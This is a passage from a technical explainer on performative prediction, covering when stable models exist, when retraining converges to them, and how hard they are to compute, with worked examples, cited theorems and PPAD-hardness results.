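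This θ is first-order stable. If it weren't, some θ′ in Θ would make ∇R(θ, θ)·(θ′ − θ) negative. Because Θ is convex, a short move from θ towards θ′ would stay in Θ. It would also end closer to θ − η∇R(θ, θ) than θ is, which is impossible because θ is the point in Θ nearest to θ − η∇R(θ, θ).

The argument requires the set of allowed weights to be convex and compact, but it doesn't require the loss to be convex. The set meets this requirement if every weight has an upper and a lower limit. A network with smooth units, such as sigmoids, therefore has a first-order stable setting however strong the feedback is. ReLU units have a kink where the slope jumps, but a set-valued version of the argument, based on Kakutani's theorem, covers them if every value between the slopes on either side counts as a slope at the kink.

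Sometimes this guarantee is of little use. Consider the network f(x) = a·tanh(wx), where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function with tanh(0) = 0. If the weights a and w are both 0, changing either one alone leaves every prediction at 0, so the gradient is zero whatever the data are. The network with these weights is therefore always first-order stable, even though it predicts 0 for every input.

A first-order stable model can even be the worst possible fit to its own data. In the waste-plant example, models range from −1 to 1, the loss is −φ² + zφ, the data are z = cθ, and no model is stable. The slope of the loss at the deployed model is

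−2θ + cθ = (c − 2)θ,

which is zero at θ = 0, so 0 is first-order stable. But on the data from 0 the loss is −φ², which is highest at exactly that point. If c is below 2, the models 1 and −1 are first-order stable too, because the loss falls only towards the outside of the interval. Each is a local minimum on its own data, although the opposite end of the interval fits better.

If c is above 2, then 0 is the only first-order stable model, and small gradient steps lead to it. With c = 3 and η = 0.1, each step multiplies θ by 0.9. The homes that the plant should avoid are at z/2 = 1.5θ, so they are always further from 0 than the plant. The town moves the plant away from them, towards 0, and the homes follow, so both approach 0. If the homes stayed put, gradient descent would move the plant away from them until it reached an end of the interval.

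A first-order stable model can also be a sensible stopping point for a developer who changes the weights gradually. In the hospital example, a network that predicts 0.417 for one group and 0 for the other is first-order stable, because a small change in the weights affects only the first group's prediction, which is already correct. A hospital that adjusts its network in small steps can therefore settle there, while one that refits completely keeps switching between the groups. However, the network it settles on predicts no risk for the second group, half of whom fall ill.

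### Small steps on samples

Developers usually train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small sample at each step. *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss* (Li and Wai, 2024) analyses this method when the developer deploys the model after every step, so that the next sample comes from the data the deployed model produces. The analysis requires the loss to be smooth but doesn't require it to be convex, and the paper calls the solutions "stationary performative stable". Stochastic gradient descent avoids having to solve a non-convex problem completely in each round, as repeated risk minimisation would.

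They prove that it converges to a biased solution, where the average gradient is small but may not be zero. A rough calculation suggests why. Let g be the gradient on the current data, and suppose the loss changes by at most K per unit of change in a data point. A step of −ηg reduces the loss on the current data by about η‖g‖². But it also changes the model by η‖g‖, which moves the data by at most Lη‖g‖ and can raise the loss by up to KLη‖g‖. The step is therefore sure to reduce the loss only while ‖g‖ is above KL. Sampling noise moves the model and the data further, which can raise this threshold.

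The threshold limits what this argument can guarantee, but the method may do better in practice. In the waste-plant example with c = 3, the gradient shrinks to zero.

Li and Wai prove one version of their result using Wasserstein-1 distance to measure changes in the data and assuming that the loss changes at a limited rate. Another version uses total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event, and assumes a bounded loss instead.

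Deploying after every gradient step is practical only if people react quickly, so the method suits a video site better than a lender.

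## When is the stable model unique, and when does retraining reach it?

The theorems of Brouwer, Kakutani and Schauder prove that a stable model exists, but not that it is unique or that retraining reaches it. By the bound in Theorem 3.5 of Perdomo and colleagues, if the loss is β-smooth and γ-strongly convex, the retraining map G multiplies the distance between any two models by at most ρ = Lβ/γ. When feedback is weak enough that ρ < 1, the stable model is unique and retraining converges to it.

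### How far apart two refits can be

Suppose a lender deploys θ in one city and θ′ in another, and the two populations react to models in the same way. Retraining on each city's data gives g = G(θ) and g′ = G(θ′). The proof compares the slopes of the expected loss on the two datasets, both taken at g′ in the direction from g to g′. It follows the continuity proof for prediction functions, but uses Wasserstein distance instead of chi-squared divergence.

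On D(θ), the best model is g, so the loss cannot fall as the lender moves from g towards g′. Strong convexity makes the slope rise by at least γ per unit of distance along the way, and therefore

∇R(g′, θ)·(g′ − g) ≥ γ‖g′ − g‖².

On D(θ′), the best model is g′, so moving from g′ back towards g cannot reduce the loss either:

∇R(g′, θ′)·(g′ − g) ≤ 0.

Only the data differ between the two left-hand sides. The gradient changes by at most β per unit of movement in a data point, and the data move by at most L‖θ − θ′‖, so the two sides differ by at most βL‖θ − θ′‖·‖g′ − g‖. Hence

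γ‖g′ − g‖² ≤ βL‖θ − θ′‖·‖g′ − g‖,

and dividing by γ‖g′ − g‖ gives ‖g′ − g‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − θ′‖. The curvature γ holds the refits together, while the movement of the data, Lβ, pushes them apart.

### Banach's theorem

If ρ is below 1, G is a contraction. If the set Θ is also complete, Banach's fixed-point theorem (1922) implies that G has exactly one fixed point and that applying G repeatedly converges to it from any starting point in Θ. A set is complete if every sequence in it whose later terms get arbitrarily close to one another converges to a point in the set.

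The proof bounds the total distance that refitting can move the model. If the first refit moves it a distance d, the later ones move it by at most ρd, ρ²d and so on, so all the moves together add up to at most d/(1 − ρ). Because this total is finite, the models converge, and because G is continuous, their limit is stable. There can't be two stable models, because refitting would leave both unchanged and also shrink the distance between them.

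Every closed set in n-dimensional space is complete, even if it is unbounded, so this result, unlike Kakutani's theorem, does not need Θ to be compact. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) uses Banach's theorem in the same way for several learners who retrain at once.

After t rounds, the distance to the stable model is at most ρᵗ times the initial distance. Cutting it to a thousandth takes up to 10 rounds when ρ = 0.5, 66 when ρ = 0.9 and 688 when ρ = 0.99. A lender who waits two years for each round of repayments could therefore need up to 132 years when ρ = 0.9, so retraining may converge too slowly to be useful if ρ is close to 1.

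Retraining usually reaches the stable model only in the limit. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that developers therefore stop once the updates fall below a chosen threshold. If the last update had size s, Banach's argument implies that the stable model is at most ρs/(1 − ρ) away. This bound is s when ρ = 0.5 and 99s when ρ = 0.99.

These figures also assume that the developer sees all of D(θ) in each round. For refits on samples, Perdomo and colleagues prove convergence to within a distance δ of the stable model only when ρ is below ½. The number of samples they require per round grows like (1/(Lδ))ᵐ, where m is the number of variables in a record. With L = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, each extra variable multiplies the required number of samples by 50. This worst-case bound is often far too pessimistic, as the coin example suggests. There, 1,000 tosses per round kept the model close to 0.25.

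### One example on both sides of the threshold

Let forecasts θ lie between 0 and 1, let the loss be ½(z − θ)², and let the outcome move away from the forecast:

z = ½ − ρ(θ − ½).

This loss has β = γ = 1 and the distribution map has L = ρ, so the feedback strength is ρ. The best refit is z, or the nearest end of the interval if z falls outside it.

| Feedback strength ρ | Retraining from θ = 0.6 |
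|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45, 0.525, 0.4875, … (converges to ½) |
| 1 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, … |
| 1.5 | 0.35, 0.725, 0.1625, 1, 0, 1, 0, … |

In all three rows, ½ is the only stable forecast, because the graph of G never rises and so can cross the rising diagonal only once. A unique stable model can therefore exist even when feedback is strong, but at ρ = 1.5 retraining ends up alternating between the two forecasts furthest from ½. The loss in that cycle is 0.78, compared with zero at ½.

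Now reverse the sign, so that the outcome moves in the same direction as the forecast:

z = ½ + 1.5(θ − ½).

L measures only how far the data move, so ρ is still 1.5. But 0, ½ and 1 are now all stable, as they were for each of the tax office's self-reinforcing forecasts. Retraining stays at ½ only if it starts exactly there. From 0.6 it goes through 0.65, 0.725 and 0.8375 to 1, and from 0.4 it ends at 0.

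The stable forecasts at 0 and 1 exist only because of the limits on θ, but several equilibria can also occur away from any limit. In the election with a bandwagon effect, forecasts of 30%, 50% and 70% all came true. The feedback had a strength of 2 between forecasts of 40% and 60% and zero elsewhere, so retraining moves nearby forecasts toward 30% or 70% and away from 50%.

Retraining can succeed even when ρ is above 1. Suppose the tax office's forecasts of under-reporting and audits are θ₁ and θ₂ as before, and average under-reporting is still 1.5 − 2θ₂, but inspectors now ignore the forecasts and average 0.6 on the audit scale. Then ρ is 2, yet retraining always finishes within two rounds. The first refit sets θ₂ to 0.6, and the second sets θ₁ to 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3. For affine retraining maps on a finite-dimensional space without limits on the forecasts, Hardt shows that retraining converges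 exactly when every eigenvalue of the feedback matrix has size below 1. Here both eigenvalues are zero. The number ρ is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector in one round, which can be much larger than the size of any eigenvalue.

### What fails without each assumption

Perdomo and colleagues describe their conditions as necessary and sufficient, but they are necessary only in the sense that if any one of them is dropped, retraining fails on some problem. Their Proposition 3.6 gives an example for each condition.

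Without strong convexity, retraining can cycle however weak the feedback is. In the earlier example with a linear loss, retraining alternates between 1 and −1 unless it starts at the stable model, 0. The loss is βyθ and the outcome is y = Lθ, so even a tiny outcome sends the best refit to one end of the interval. With β = 1 and L = 0.001, each switch appears to reduce the loss by 0.002, so a developer who ignored such small gains would stop at once.

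Adding a quadratic term (γ/2)θ² to this loss changes the best refit to −ρθ, cut off at −1 and 1. Retraining then converges to 0 if γ is larger than Lβ, which is 0.001 with these numbers.

The example for a loss that is strongly convex but not smooth has a kink whose position depends on the data. With specific numbers, the loss is

30·max(−1, yθ) + ½(θ − 1)²,

and the outcome is y = 0.1θ. From θ = 2 the outcome is 0.2, and the best refit is −5, where the first term reaches its minimum. From −5 the outcome is −0.5, and the best refit is 2. Retraining repeats this forever, although θ = ¼ is stable. A small change in y moves the kink past a model and changes the slope there abruptly, so no finite β exists.

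The watch-time rule with s = 1 and b = L is an example where only the condition ρ < 1 fails. It has no stable forecast at L = 1. At any larger L it has exactly one, but retraining moves away from it. *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (2021) also constructs a problem with no equilibrium when ρ ≥ 1. So on an unbounded set, no weaker limit on ρ alone could guarantee existence. On a compact set a stable model still exists when ρ is 1 or more, though it can be hard to compute.

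### Smaller steps

A developer can also take one gradient step on the current data, deploy the result, and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this converges when L is below

γ / ((β + γ)(1 + 1.5ηβ)),

for a step size η of at most 2/(β + γ). As η shrinks to zero, the limit on L rises to γ/(β + γ), which is still below the γ/β that full refitting allows. They left open whether this gap was real.

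The family of forecasts suggests that the gradient theorem's limit on L is stricter than necessary. With β = γ = 1 and η = 1, a gradient step from θ leads to θ − (θ − z) = z, which is the full refit. The gradient theorem covers this procedure only for L below 0.2, while Theorem 3.5 covers it for L up to 1.

A short calculation closes the gap in general. Let V(θ) = ∇R(θ, θ) be the gradient that the developer sees when θ is in use. Changing the model while holding the data fixed contributes at least γ to the rise in V along the line between two models, and the movement of the data takes away at most Lβ. Therefore

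(V(θ) − V(θ′))·(θ − θ′) ≥ γ(1 − ρ)‖θ − θ′‖².

V changes by at most K = β(1 + L) per unit of change in the model. One gradient step then multiplies the squared distance between two models by at most 1 − 2ηγ(1 − ρ) + η²K². If ρ < 1, this factor is below 1 for every small enough η. *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions* (2020) likewise finds that ρ "sharply characterizes" when basic stochastic algorithms converge.

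These algorithms are slower than full refits. According to the summary in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, the expected squared distance to the stable model falls in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of steps on sampled data. Reducing the distance to a tenth therefore takes about 100 times as many steps.

Small gradient steps can also converge where full refits fail, because the calculation requires only that V rise steadily between any two models. In the family with self-defeating feedback, V(θ) = (1 + ρ)(θ − ½), which rises faster when feedback is stronger. At ρ = 1.5, each gradient step with η = 0.1 shrinks the distance to ½ by a quarter. In the original tax example, where full refits cycle, steps with η = 0.2 converge to (0.5, 0.5). But if feedback is self-reinforcing with ρ = 1.5, V(θ) = −0.5(θ − ½), and every gradient step moves the forecast away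 from ½.

Damping works similarly. The developer refits completely but adds a penalty (λ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖² for moving from the deployed model θ to the new model θ′. With a convex loss, this doesn't change which models are stable, because the penalty has zero slope at θ′ = θ. With λ = 1, the family's new forecast is halfway between the old forecast and the full refit. When feedback is self-defeating with ρ = 1.5, retraining from 0.6 gives 0.475, 0.506 and 0.498. When it is self-reinforcing with ρ = 0.5, the same damping slows convergence, and the distance to ½ shrinks by a quarter each round instead of a half. A guarantee that depends only on ρ has to hold for both signs of the feedback, which explains why Khorsandi and colleagues find no better guaranteed rate for damped retraining.

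Hardt shows that if the response is affine, the developer can calculate the stable model from two refits, even when retraining would never reach it. At ρ = 1.5, the self-defeating forecasts go from 0.6 to 0.35 to 0.725. The changes are −0.25 and 0.375, and their ratio, −1.5, is the feedback b. The first refit equals s + 0.6b, which gives s = 1.25, so the stable forecast is s/(1 − b) = 1.25/2.5 = ½. Because the method divides one change by another, sampling noise can ruin the estimate when the changes are small. Hardt also points out that if the environment changes between rounds, the ratio no longer measures b alone.

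### A simulated lender

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a simulation based on 18,357 people from a public credit dataset, 45% of whom had defaulted. A logistic regression predicted default from 10 features. Applicants could change three of them: the share of their available credit they used, their number of open credit lines, and their number of real-estate loans. They assumed that each applicant would lower each of these by L times its weight in the model, and that this wouldn't change whether anyone repaid.

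The researchers added a penalty with γ = 1,000/18,357 (about 0.054) to make the loss strongly convex. Since β was at least 2, Theorem 3.5 could cover only sensitivities below about 0.027, and L = 0.01 was the only value they tried that met the theorem's condition. Full refitting converged within a few rounds for small L and diverged for large L. In a version with two adjustable features, refitting settled near the performative optimum when L was small and oscillated when L was large.

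Gradient steps also converged for small L, although every value tested was above the gradient theorem's limit, which is about 0.007 in this simulation. This is evidence that the limit is stricter than necessary, as the calculation above implies.

The divergence at large L depends on the simulation's penalty applying to every parameter, including the intercept. All applicants shift their features by the same amount, so a model could absorb the whole shift by changing its intercept, but the penalty discourages this. If the intercept were not penalized, the other weights would reach their final values after one refit and the intercept after two, for any L. (The loss would then no longer be strongly convex, so Theorem 3.5 wouldn't apply.) The simulation therefore illustrates the theorem but is weak evidence that retraining would diverge at an actual lender.

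### Training on data from earlier rounds

Khorsandi and colleagues prove that the bound ρᵗ is tight. In their example, the loss is (γ/2)(θ − βz/γ)² and the average outcome is Lθ, so each refit multiplies θ by exactly ρ. Any faster guarantee requires further assumptions about the problem or a different procedure.

The developer can instead refit on a weighted mix of the data from all rounds so far. Mixing doesn't change which models are stable, because once the model stops changing, every new round adds data from the same distribution. Khorsandi and colleagues show that no choice of weights can guarantee that the distance to the stable model shrinks faster than (ρ/2)ᵗ. In their example, the model has many parameters, and each affects only the data that determine itself and the next one. Each round can move at most one more parameter away from zero, so after t rounds the later parameters are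 still at zero, whatever the weights.

They also prove that mixing can help. For prediction functions and chi-squared divergence, under a stricter sensitivity assumption, averaging the last two rounds' data guarantees convergence for multipliers up to 2/√3 (about 1.155) instead of 1. The guarantee weakens for longer windows, and with more than five rounds it covers fewer problems than the guarantee for plain retraining. With two rounds, the guaranteed convergence is faster than plain retraining's only if the multiplier is above about 0.87.

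In the family of forecasts, whether old data help again depends on the sign of the feedback. If the feedback is self-defeating with ρ = 1.5, plain retraining ends in a cycle. Refitting on the pooled data from all rounds instead takes the forecast from 0.6 to 0.35, 0.538, 0.506 and 0.502, because the old data contain errors in both directions, which cancel. If the feedback is self-reinforcing with ρ = 0.9, the errors all have the same sign, and pooling slows convergence. After 100 rounds, the forecast's distance from ½ is still 59% of its initial value with pooling, compared with 0.003% with plain retraining.

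Khorsandi and colleagues tried windows of one, two and four rounds, the latest half of the rounds, and all rounds. They used a credit simulation like that of Mofakhami and colleagues and averaged 500 runs of each method. They measured the loss shift, which is how much a newly deployed model's loss changes when applicants react to it. Going from one round to two nearly halved the loss shift, especially early on, and longer windows reduced it further but by less and less. The time and memory for each refit grow in proportion to the window.

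A small loss shift is weaker evidence of convergence than it appears, because the shift is also small whenever the model has barely moved. The pooled forecasts with ρ = 0.9 would show a small shift while still far from the stable forecast. A better check is to refit on the newest data alone and see how far the model moves.

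## How hard is it to compute a stable model that is known to exist?

Kakutani's theorem proves that a stable model exists but gives no procedure for finding one. Retraining finds one when ρ < 1, but for larger ρ it may cycle forever, as it did for the tax office. Anagnostides and colleagues show that once ρ is slightly above 1, no procedure, including retraining, is likely to be fast on every problem. Their proof relates the search for a stable model to PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution, though finding it may require following a very long path.

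### A walk through coloured triangles

The standard example of such a search comes from Sperner's lemma, which concerns a triangle with corners A₁, A₂ and A₃ that is divided into small triangles. Each corner of a small triangle has one of three colours. A₁ must have colour 1, A₂ colour 2 and A₃ colour 3, and a corner on a side of the large triangle must have the colour of one of that side's two ends. Corners inside the large triangle may have any colour. Every colouring that follows these rules produces at least one small triangle with corners of all three colours.

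The proof treats the small triangles as rooms and every edge that joins colour 1 to colour 2 as a door. A room with all three colours has one door, and every other room has two doors or none. The colours along the side from A₁ to A₂ begin with 1 and end with 2, so they change an odd number of times, which gives this side an odd number of outer doors. The other two sides have none. A walker who enters by an outer door and leaves each two-door room by its other door can never re-enter a room, because that room would need a third door. The walk therefore ends in a three-coloured room or leaves through another outer door. Walks that end outside use up the outer doors in pairs, and since the number of outer doors is odd, at least one walk ends in a three-coloured room.

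Retraining produces a colouring of this kind. Suppose the available models form a triangle, so that each model is a weighted average of the three corners, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Refitting doesn't change this sum, so the positive weights cannot all rise. A model gets colour i if weight i is positive and refitting doesn't raise it. These colours obey Sperner's rules. In a tiny three-coloured triangle, refitting fails to raise weight 1 at one corner, weight 2 at another and weight 3 at the third. If G is continuous, refitting therefore barely changes any of the weights in the tiny triangle, so every model there is approximately stable.

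The difficulty is the length of the walk. A short program can specify the colours on a grid with 2ⁿ steps per side, but for n = 50 that grid has about 6 × 10²⁹ points, and the walk may visit a large share of them. Christos Papadimitriou introduced the class PPAD (polynomial parity arguments on directed graphs) in the 1990s. It consists of the search problems that translate efficiently into following such a path from a known start to an unknown end. A problem is PPAD-hard if every problem in the class translates efficiently into it, and PPAD-complete if it also belongs to the class. Finding a three-coloured triangle is PPAD-complete, and so is finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game.

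Finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete, as is finding a Nash equilibrium, so a fast general method for either problem would also solve the other. Nobody has found such a method in decades of trying, which is good evidence, but not proof, that none exists. If P = NP, both problems would be easy. PPAD-completeness describes only the hardest instances of a problem. In a two-player zero-sum game, for example, linear programming finds an equilibrium quickly.

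### Hiding a fixed-point problem in the data

Anagnostides and colleagues use a very simple family of problems. The loss is

ℓ(z; θ) = ½‖θ‖² − θ·z,

and deploying θ produces a single data point, z = g(θ), which lies in Θ. The gradient of the loss is θ − z, so the best refit is z itself and G(θ) = g(θ). Here β = γ = 1, and ρ is the largest factor by which g stretches the distance between two models.

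Now take any continuous map T from Θ to itself whose fixed points are hard to find, and let the population respond with

g(θ) = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ), with λ between 0 and 1.

Each refit moves the model a fraction λ of the way towards T(θ), so the stable models are exactly the fixed points of T. If T stretches distances by at most a factor K, then ρ is at most 1 − λ + λK, which approaches 1 as λ shrinks. But when λ is small, refitting moves every model only slightly. With K = 10 and λ = 0.01, ρ is at most 1.09, but to find a point that T moves by no more than 0.1, the developer has to find a model that refitting moves by no more than 0.001. In this family, lowering ρ towards 1 makes unstable models harder to tell from stable ones without making the stable model any easier to find, which is why every hardness result here concerns ρ and the accuracy ε together.

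### Affine responses

The most striking of these results, Theorem 3.4, needs only squared loss, an affine response and parameters between 0 and 1. Call a model ε-stable if it meets the condition for first-order stability to within ε:

∇R(θ, θ)·(θ′ − θ) ≥ −ε for every θ′ in Θ.

With a convex loss, this implies that no other model beats θ by more than ε on the data that θ produces. The theorem states that finding an ε-stable model is PPAD-hard even when

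ρ ≤ 1 + ε/ε′, where ε′ = 0.088/6 ≈ 0.0147.

For ε = 0.001, this covers problems with ρ no higher than 1.068.

The proof starts from a problem that Bernasconi and colleagues showed to be PPAD-complete in 2024: given a matrix M and a vector b, find a θ in the cube with (θ′ − θ)·(Mθ + b) ≥ −ε′ for every θ′ in the cube. The absolute values in each row and column of M add up to at most 1, so M never lengthens a vector. Let the average outcome be θ − (ε/ε′)(Mθ + b). The gradient at the deployed model is then (ε/ε′)(Mθ + b), so an ε-stable model solves the problem to accuracy ε′. The response stretches distances by at most a factor of 1 + ε/ε′, which gives the limit on ρ.

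Computing a stable model can be hard even when responses are affine, because the parameters are limited to values between 0 and 1. Each parameter of a stable model may be at 0, at 1 or in between, which gives 3ᵈ patterns for d parameters. Once the developer knows the right pattern, they can find the remaining values by solving linear equations, which a computer does quickly. The tax office had two forecasts and so only nine patterns to check, but with 50 parameters there are about 7 × 10²³.

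More data wouldn't help either. Ignoring sampling error, d + 1 well-chosen deployments fully determine an affine response in d dimensions, so the developer can know exactly how people will react to every model and still be unable to compute a stable one.

Theorem 3.4 shows that the problem remains hard even when the required accuracy ε stays fixed as the number of parameters grows. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) cites a similar 2016 result by Rubinstein for general maps on the cube, with a constant accuracy and a constant stretching factor.

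Developers often cap the length of the weight vector instead of each weight, which makes Θ a ball rather than a cube. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore extend the hardness result to every convex, compact set that contains a small ball and fits inside a large one. They place a Sperner triangle inside the set and replace its three colours with three inward-pointing arrows of equal length that sum to zero. Averaging the arrows over at least 16 nearby points makes the map continuous. The average can be close to zero only where all three colours meet, and outside the triangle the arrows point back towards it, so any sufficiently accurate solution can be used to find a three-coloured triangle.

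This construction needs only two parameters, but it requires accuracy of order 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the length of the problem's description. For n = 50, that is about 10⁻¹⁵. Sampling error usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so measuring a response that precisely would take roughly 10³⁰ observations. The two-parameter result therefore concerns computation in principle and has little bearing on a developer who learns from data.

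### How many refits any method needs

PPAD-hardness rests on the belief that the class contains hard problems. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a bound that needs no such belief, for methods that learn about the population only by deploying a model and seeing the refit. They build on a 1989 theorem by Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis, which says that finding a point that T moves by at most ε takes at least

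(c(1/ε − 10)M)ᵈ⁻²

evaluations of T in the worst case, where d is at least 3, c is a constant and M is now the largest factor by which T(θ) − θ stretches distances. Under the encoding above, a refit reveals exactly as much as an evaluation of T. The number of refits can therefore grow exponentially with d, even when ρ is only slightly above 1. This bound cannot hold for affine responses, where d + 1 deployments reveal everything, so it must come from more irregular ones.

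The size of the bound depends heavily on c. Diakonikolas (2025), in *Pushing the Complexity Boundaries of Fixed-Point Equations*, reports that c is proven to be at least 10⁻⁵ and conjectured to be close to 1. With c = 1, M = 1, ε = 0.01 and 22 parameters, the bound is about 10³⁹ refits. With c = 10⁻⁵, it exceeds one refit only when ε is below 0.00001.

The 1989 theorem measures distance by the largest change in any one parameter, whereas ρ uses Euclidean distance. Diakonikolas describes a 2025 result by Attias and colleagues that gives an exponential bound for Euclidean distance on a ball and still holds after small random changes to the problem. The hard cases are therefore not isolated, although someone still has to construct the problem that is randomly changed.

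### What works at ρ = 1

Plain retraining can already fail at ρ = 1. When the outcome was 1 − θ, it alternated between 0.6 and 0.4. Halpern iteration, which dates from 1967, fixes this by mixing each refit with the first model θ₀:

θₖ₊₁ = λₖθ₀ + (1 − λₖ)G(θₖ), for example with λₖ = 1/(k + 2).

The weight on the first model fades over time. From 0.6, the forecasts are now 0.5, 0.533, 0.5, 0.52, 0.5 and 0.514, and they converge to ½. In general, the distance by which a refit would move the model falls in proportion to 1/k after k rounds, whatever the number of parameters. (Damped retraining, which moves halfway to the refit, happens to solve this example in one round. In the worst case, though, its error falls only like 1/√k, so an error of 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 rounds instead of 100.)

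A small error in this sense doesn't imply that a stable model is near. Suppose the best refit is always θ + 0.001, up to a limit of 1. Then ρ = 1 and only the forecast 1 is stable, but refitting moves a forecast of 0 by just 0.001. *Polynomial-time computation of ℓₚ-contraction fixed points for even p* (2026) points out that finding a model with a small error and finding one near a stable model are equivalent, up to polynomial factors, when every refit is a contraction, but not always when refits merely don't increase distances. In the latter case, if distance is measured by the largest change in any parameter, as is common, no method is guaranteed to get close to a stable model in any finite number of evaluations.

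If the model has few parameters, the ellipsoid method needs far fewer refits than Halpern iteration. When ρ is at most 1, a refit is never further from a stable model θ* than the deployed model was:

‖G(θ) − θ*‖ ≤ ‖θ − θ*‖.

So θ* must be on the refit's side of the plane halfway between θ and G(θ), and one deployment rules out everything on the other side. By always deploying a model near the centre of what remains, the developer shrinks the region quickly. With one parameter, this amounts to bisection. The running time is polynomial in d and log(1/ε) and, unlike retraining's, doesn't blow up as ρ approaches 1. According to Diakonikolas, the best possible number of evaluations in low dimensions is of order d·log(1/ε), which for 10 parameters and ε = 10⁻⁶ is a few hundred, compared with about a million for Halpern iteration. (These counts assume exact refits. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback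 Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* gives the first guarantee from finite samples at exactly ρ = 1.)

These methods use Euclidean distance. Halpern iteration still works for other distances, but Anagnostides and colleagues show that finding a very accurate stable model can be as hard as solving simple stochastic games when distance is measured by the largest change in any parameter. This is true even when every refit brings any two models closer together. In simple stochastic games, two players and chance move a token around a network, and whether these games can be solved in polynomial time is a long-standing open problem.

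### Just above ρ = 1

Diakonikolas shows that Halpern iteration can tolerate a little stretching if the weight λ on the first model stays constant. Each round then multiplies the gap between successive models by at most (1 − λ)ρ, and if this is below 1, they settle at a model where

G(θ) − θ = (λ/(1 − λ))(θ − θ₀).

If no two models in Θ are more than a distance Δ apart, a refit moves this model by at most Δλ/(1 − λ). To keep that distance below ε, the developer needs λ/(1 − λ) < ε/Δ. The condition (1 − λ)ρ < 1 then requires ρ < 1 + ε/Δ. The number of refits is roughly proportional to 1/ε, as long as ρ isn't too close to 1 + ε/Δ.

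For instance, suppose a forecast of θ leads to an outcome of ½ − 1.05(θ − ½). Plain retraining from 0.6 ends up alternating between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.1, the forecasts settle at about 0.505, and a round of plain retraining from there would move them by only 0.011.

The ellipsoid method also works beyond ρ = 1, but over a much narrower range. Anagnostides and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.5 that if ρ is at most 1 + ε, the method finds a model whose accuracy is of order ε^¼. For an accuracy of 0.1, ρ can therefore exceed 1 by roughly 10⁻⁴, and for an accuracy of 0.01, by only roughly 10⁻⁸. The running time still grows only with log(1/ε).

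| Feedback strength ρ | Finding an ε-stable model |
|---|---|
| below 1 | Plain retraining works, but close to 1 the number of refits grows like log(1/ε)/(1 − ρ) |
| at most 1 | Halpern iteration takes about 1/ε refits; the ellipsoid method takes time polynomial in d and log(1/ε) |
| up to 1 + (small constant)·ε⁴ | The ellipsoid method still works (Anagnostides and colleagues) |
| up to 1 + (small constant)·ε | Halpern iteration with a constant weight takes slightly more than 1/ε refits (Diakonikolas) |
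| up to 1 + (large constant)·ε | PPAD-hard, and some problems need exponentially many refits in d (Anagnostides and colleagues) |

The last two limits depend on ε in the same way, so the change from easy to hard is abrupt. Their constants differ, however. Halpern iteration works up to 1 + ε/Δ, where Δ is √d for a cube, while Theorem 3.4 allows ρ up to about 1 + 68ε. The two results also measure accuracy differently, one by how far a refit moves the model and the other by the slope of the loss.

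### Does the worst case matter in practice?

The hardness applies to finding a single, accurately stable model, and a developer can settle for a less accurate one or a mixture. At any ρ between 1 and 2, Diakonikolas's adaptive algorithm, which doesn't need to know ρ, quickly finds a model that a refit would move by little more than (ρ − 1)Δ. At ρ = 1.1, that is about a tenth of the largest distance between two models, which is coarse but better than retraining that cycles from one end of the range to the other. Finding a stable mixture also avoids the hardness, at any ρ, if the loss is convex.

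Adding a penalty that makes the loss more strongly convex can also bring ρ below 1, but it changes the problem and, as Anagnostides and colleagues warn, may remove the equilibria that matter. When the outcome was ½ + 1.5(θ − ½), the stable forecasts were 0, ½ and 1. With a penalty of ½θ², the best refit is half the outcome, so every round brings forecasts closer together and retraining always converges to 0, the only remaining equilibrium.

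Finding a stable model can also be easy even with many parameters, because the difficulty depends on how many features of the model people react to. Suppose a bank's model has a thousand parameters, but applicants react only to the weight w that it gives to open credit lines, which the bank keeps between 0 and 1. Suppose also that the data vary continuously with w and the best refit is always unique. The bank can deploy a model with w = ½ and refit it. If the new weight is higher than ½, some stable model has a weight between ½ and 1. Otherwise, some stable model has a weight between 0 and ½. Repeating this at the midpoint of the remaining interval halves it each time, so ten deployments narrow a stable model's weight down to a thousandth of its range, however strong the feedback.

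Structure in the response can make a stable model easier to compute, even when there are many parameters. Small gradient steps solved the original tax example, where ρ = 2, because the gradient V(θ) rose steadily between any two models. Even if V is sometimes flat, polynomial-time methods find an ε-stable model at any ρ as long as V never falls. For squared loss and an affine response with matrix A, V never falls when no eigenvalue of (A + Aᵀ)/2 exceeds 1, which a computer can check quickly.

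An approximately stable model is also tractable to compute when feedback is purely reinforcing, meaning that raising any forecast never lowers any average outcome. If the loss is squared error on the cube, a developer can start with every forecast at 0 and retrain repeatedly, and no forecast will ever fall. The forecasts can rise by at most d in total, so after at most d/ε rounds the developer reaches a model for which another refit would move no forecast by more than ε.

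Hard problems therefore must combine strong reinforcement in some directions with opposition in others. This combination isn't obviously rare, and the bank example may already have it. But it doesn't guarantee hardness, and the constructed examples give little evidence about whether real borrowers' responses are as intricate as a Sperner colouring.

Diakonikolas identifies another tractable class of responses. These may stretch the distance between two models by up to about 40% if a refit would move at least one of them a long way, but hardly at all if both are nearly stable. For such responses, about Δ/ε refits suffice. The class would describe a population that overreacts to badly fitting models and reacts less strongly near an equilibrium, though whether any real population behaves this way is an empirical question.

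### Strategic classification

Applicants who change their records to get accepted are a natural test case, because they choose their changes by weighing costs and benefits rather than following an arbitrary map. In the standard model of strategic classification, which Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues introduced in 2016, a decision-maker publishes a classifier, and applicants make the changes that maximise their chance of acceptance minus the cost of the changes. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open how hard it is to find a stable classifier in this model, but suspect it may be easier than the general problem.

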